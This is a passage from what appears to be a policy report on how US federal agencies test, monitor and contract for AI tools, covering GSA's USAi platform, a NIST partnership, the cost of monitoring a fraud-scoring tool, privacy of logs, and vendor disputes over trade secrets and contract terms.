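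Federal agencies can test generative AI for free on USAi, a platform GSA launched in 2025. By June 2026, more than 25 agencies were using it, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). GSA officials told GAO that they were testing the reliability of several AI products before awarding multi-year contracts. They also reused contract terms that had worked in earlier purchases.

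In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI (CAISSI in NIST's recent news), to improve these tests. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the two bodies plan to produce guidelines for testing AI before use and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. They intend these tools to suit each agency's mission, which would be an advance on general tests of a model's capability.

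Shared testing can show that one model summarises documents better than another, or that a new version has got worse at arithmetic. Even if it improves, it cannot show GSA's staff whether a chatbot explains a particular benefit correctly, or whether a fraud score wrongly flags self-employed people. USAi is for generative AI, so an agency that buys a fraud score would need its own tests anyway.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

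Rao and colleagues heard repeatedly that monitoring costs too much. The cost should be proportionate to the harm a tool can do, so a tool that sorts internal emails does not need 400 investigations a month. The cost looks reasonable for the fraud tool, which finds about 180 more frauds a month than random checks of the same number of claims would. Monitoring takes about two and a half staff hours for each extra fraud. An agency should not buy a tool whose benefits can't cover the cost of monitoring it.

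Privacy is a harder problem. The log would show who claimed benefits, when, and how suspicious the tool rated them. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that even timestamps can help identify people, and that the law may prevent a company from sharing logs without consent. The agency can reduce the risk by keeping the log on its own systems, replacing names with codes and giving outsiders only totals, as Amsterdam did with journalists. But it needs to keep the list that links codes to names so that it can find people harmed by a fault. It should store that list separately, limit who can open it and set a date for deleting it.

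Random checks intrude on people too. In the example, 392 of the 400 people investigated each month have done nothing wrong, and nothing about their claims looked suspicious. Investigators should start with records the agency already holds and contact people only if those records leave a doubt. The agency should keep paying people while it investigates them.

Vendors object mainly over trade secrets and how much the government demands. GSA has drafted a standard AI clause that would give the government ownership of all data inputs and outputs and any custom development, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Owning the outputs would give the government control of the logs. But a coalition of contractors argues in CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) that the clause is too broad and could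 discourage companies from using AI in government work.

The contractors' worry is plausible, and the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* also warns that unrealistic demands can prolong a negotiation or make it fail. Vague demands are also a problem. The privacy group EPIC objects that GSA's draft would let the government test models against its own benchmarks for "unbiased AI principles" that it has not defined. A vendor cannot know in advance whether it will pass such a test, but it can plan for a promise that at least 35% of flags will be correct if the contract explains how the agency will count correct flags.

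Most of the nine steps don't require the vendor to reveal trade secrets. The vendor has to accept test cases, return scores, label its versions and give notice of changes, none of which would help a competitor copy the model. Most of the vendors who spoke to Kuehnert and colleagues supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it could set their products apart. The description of the training data is the most sensitive item, and a vendor could provide it in confidence or through an independent auditor. If a tool can stop someone's benefits and the vendor won't let the agency run its own tests, the agency should buy from somebody else, because it would have to take the vendor's word for the results.
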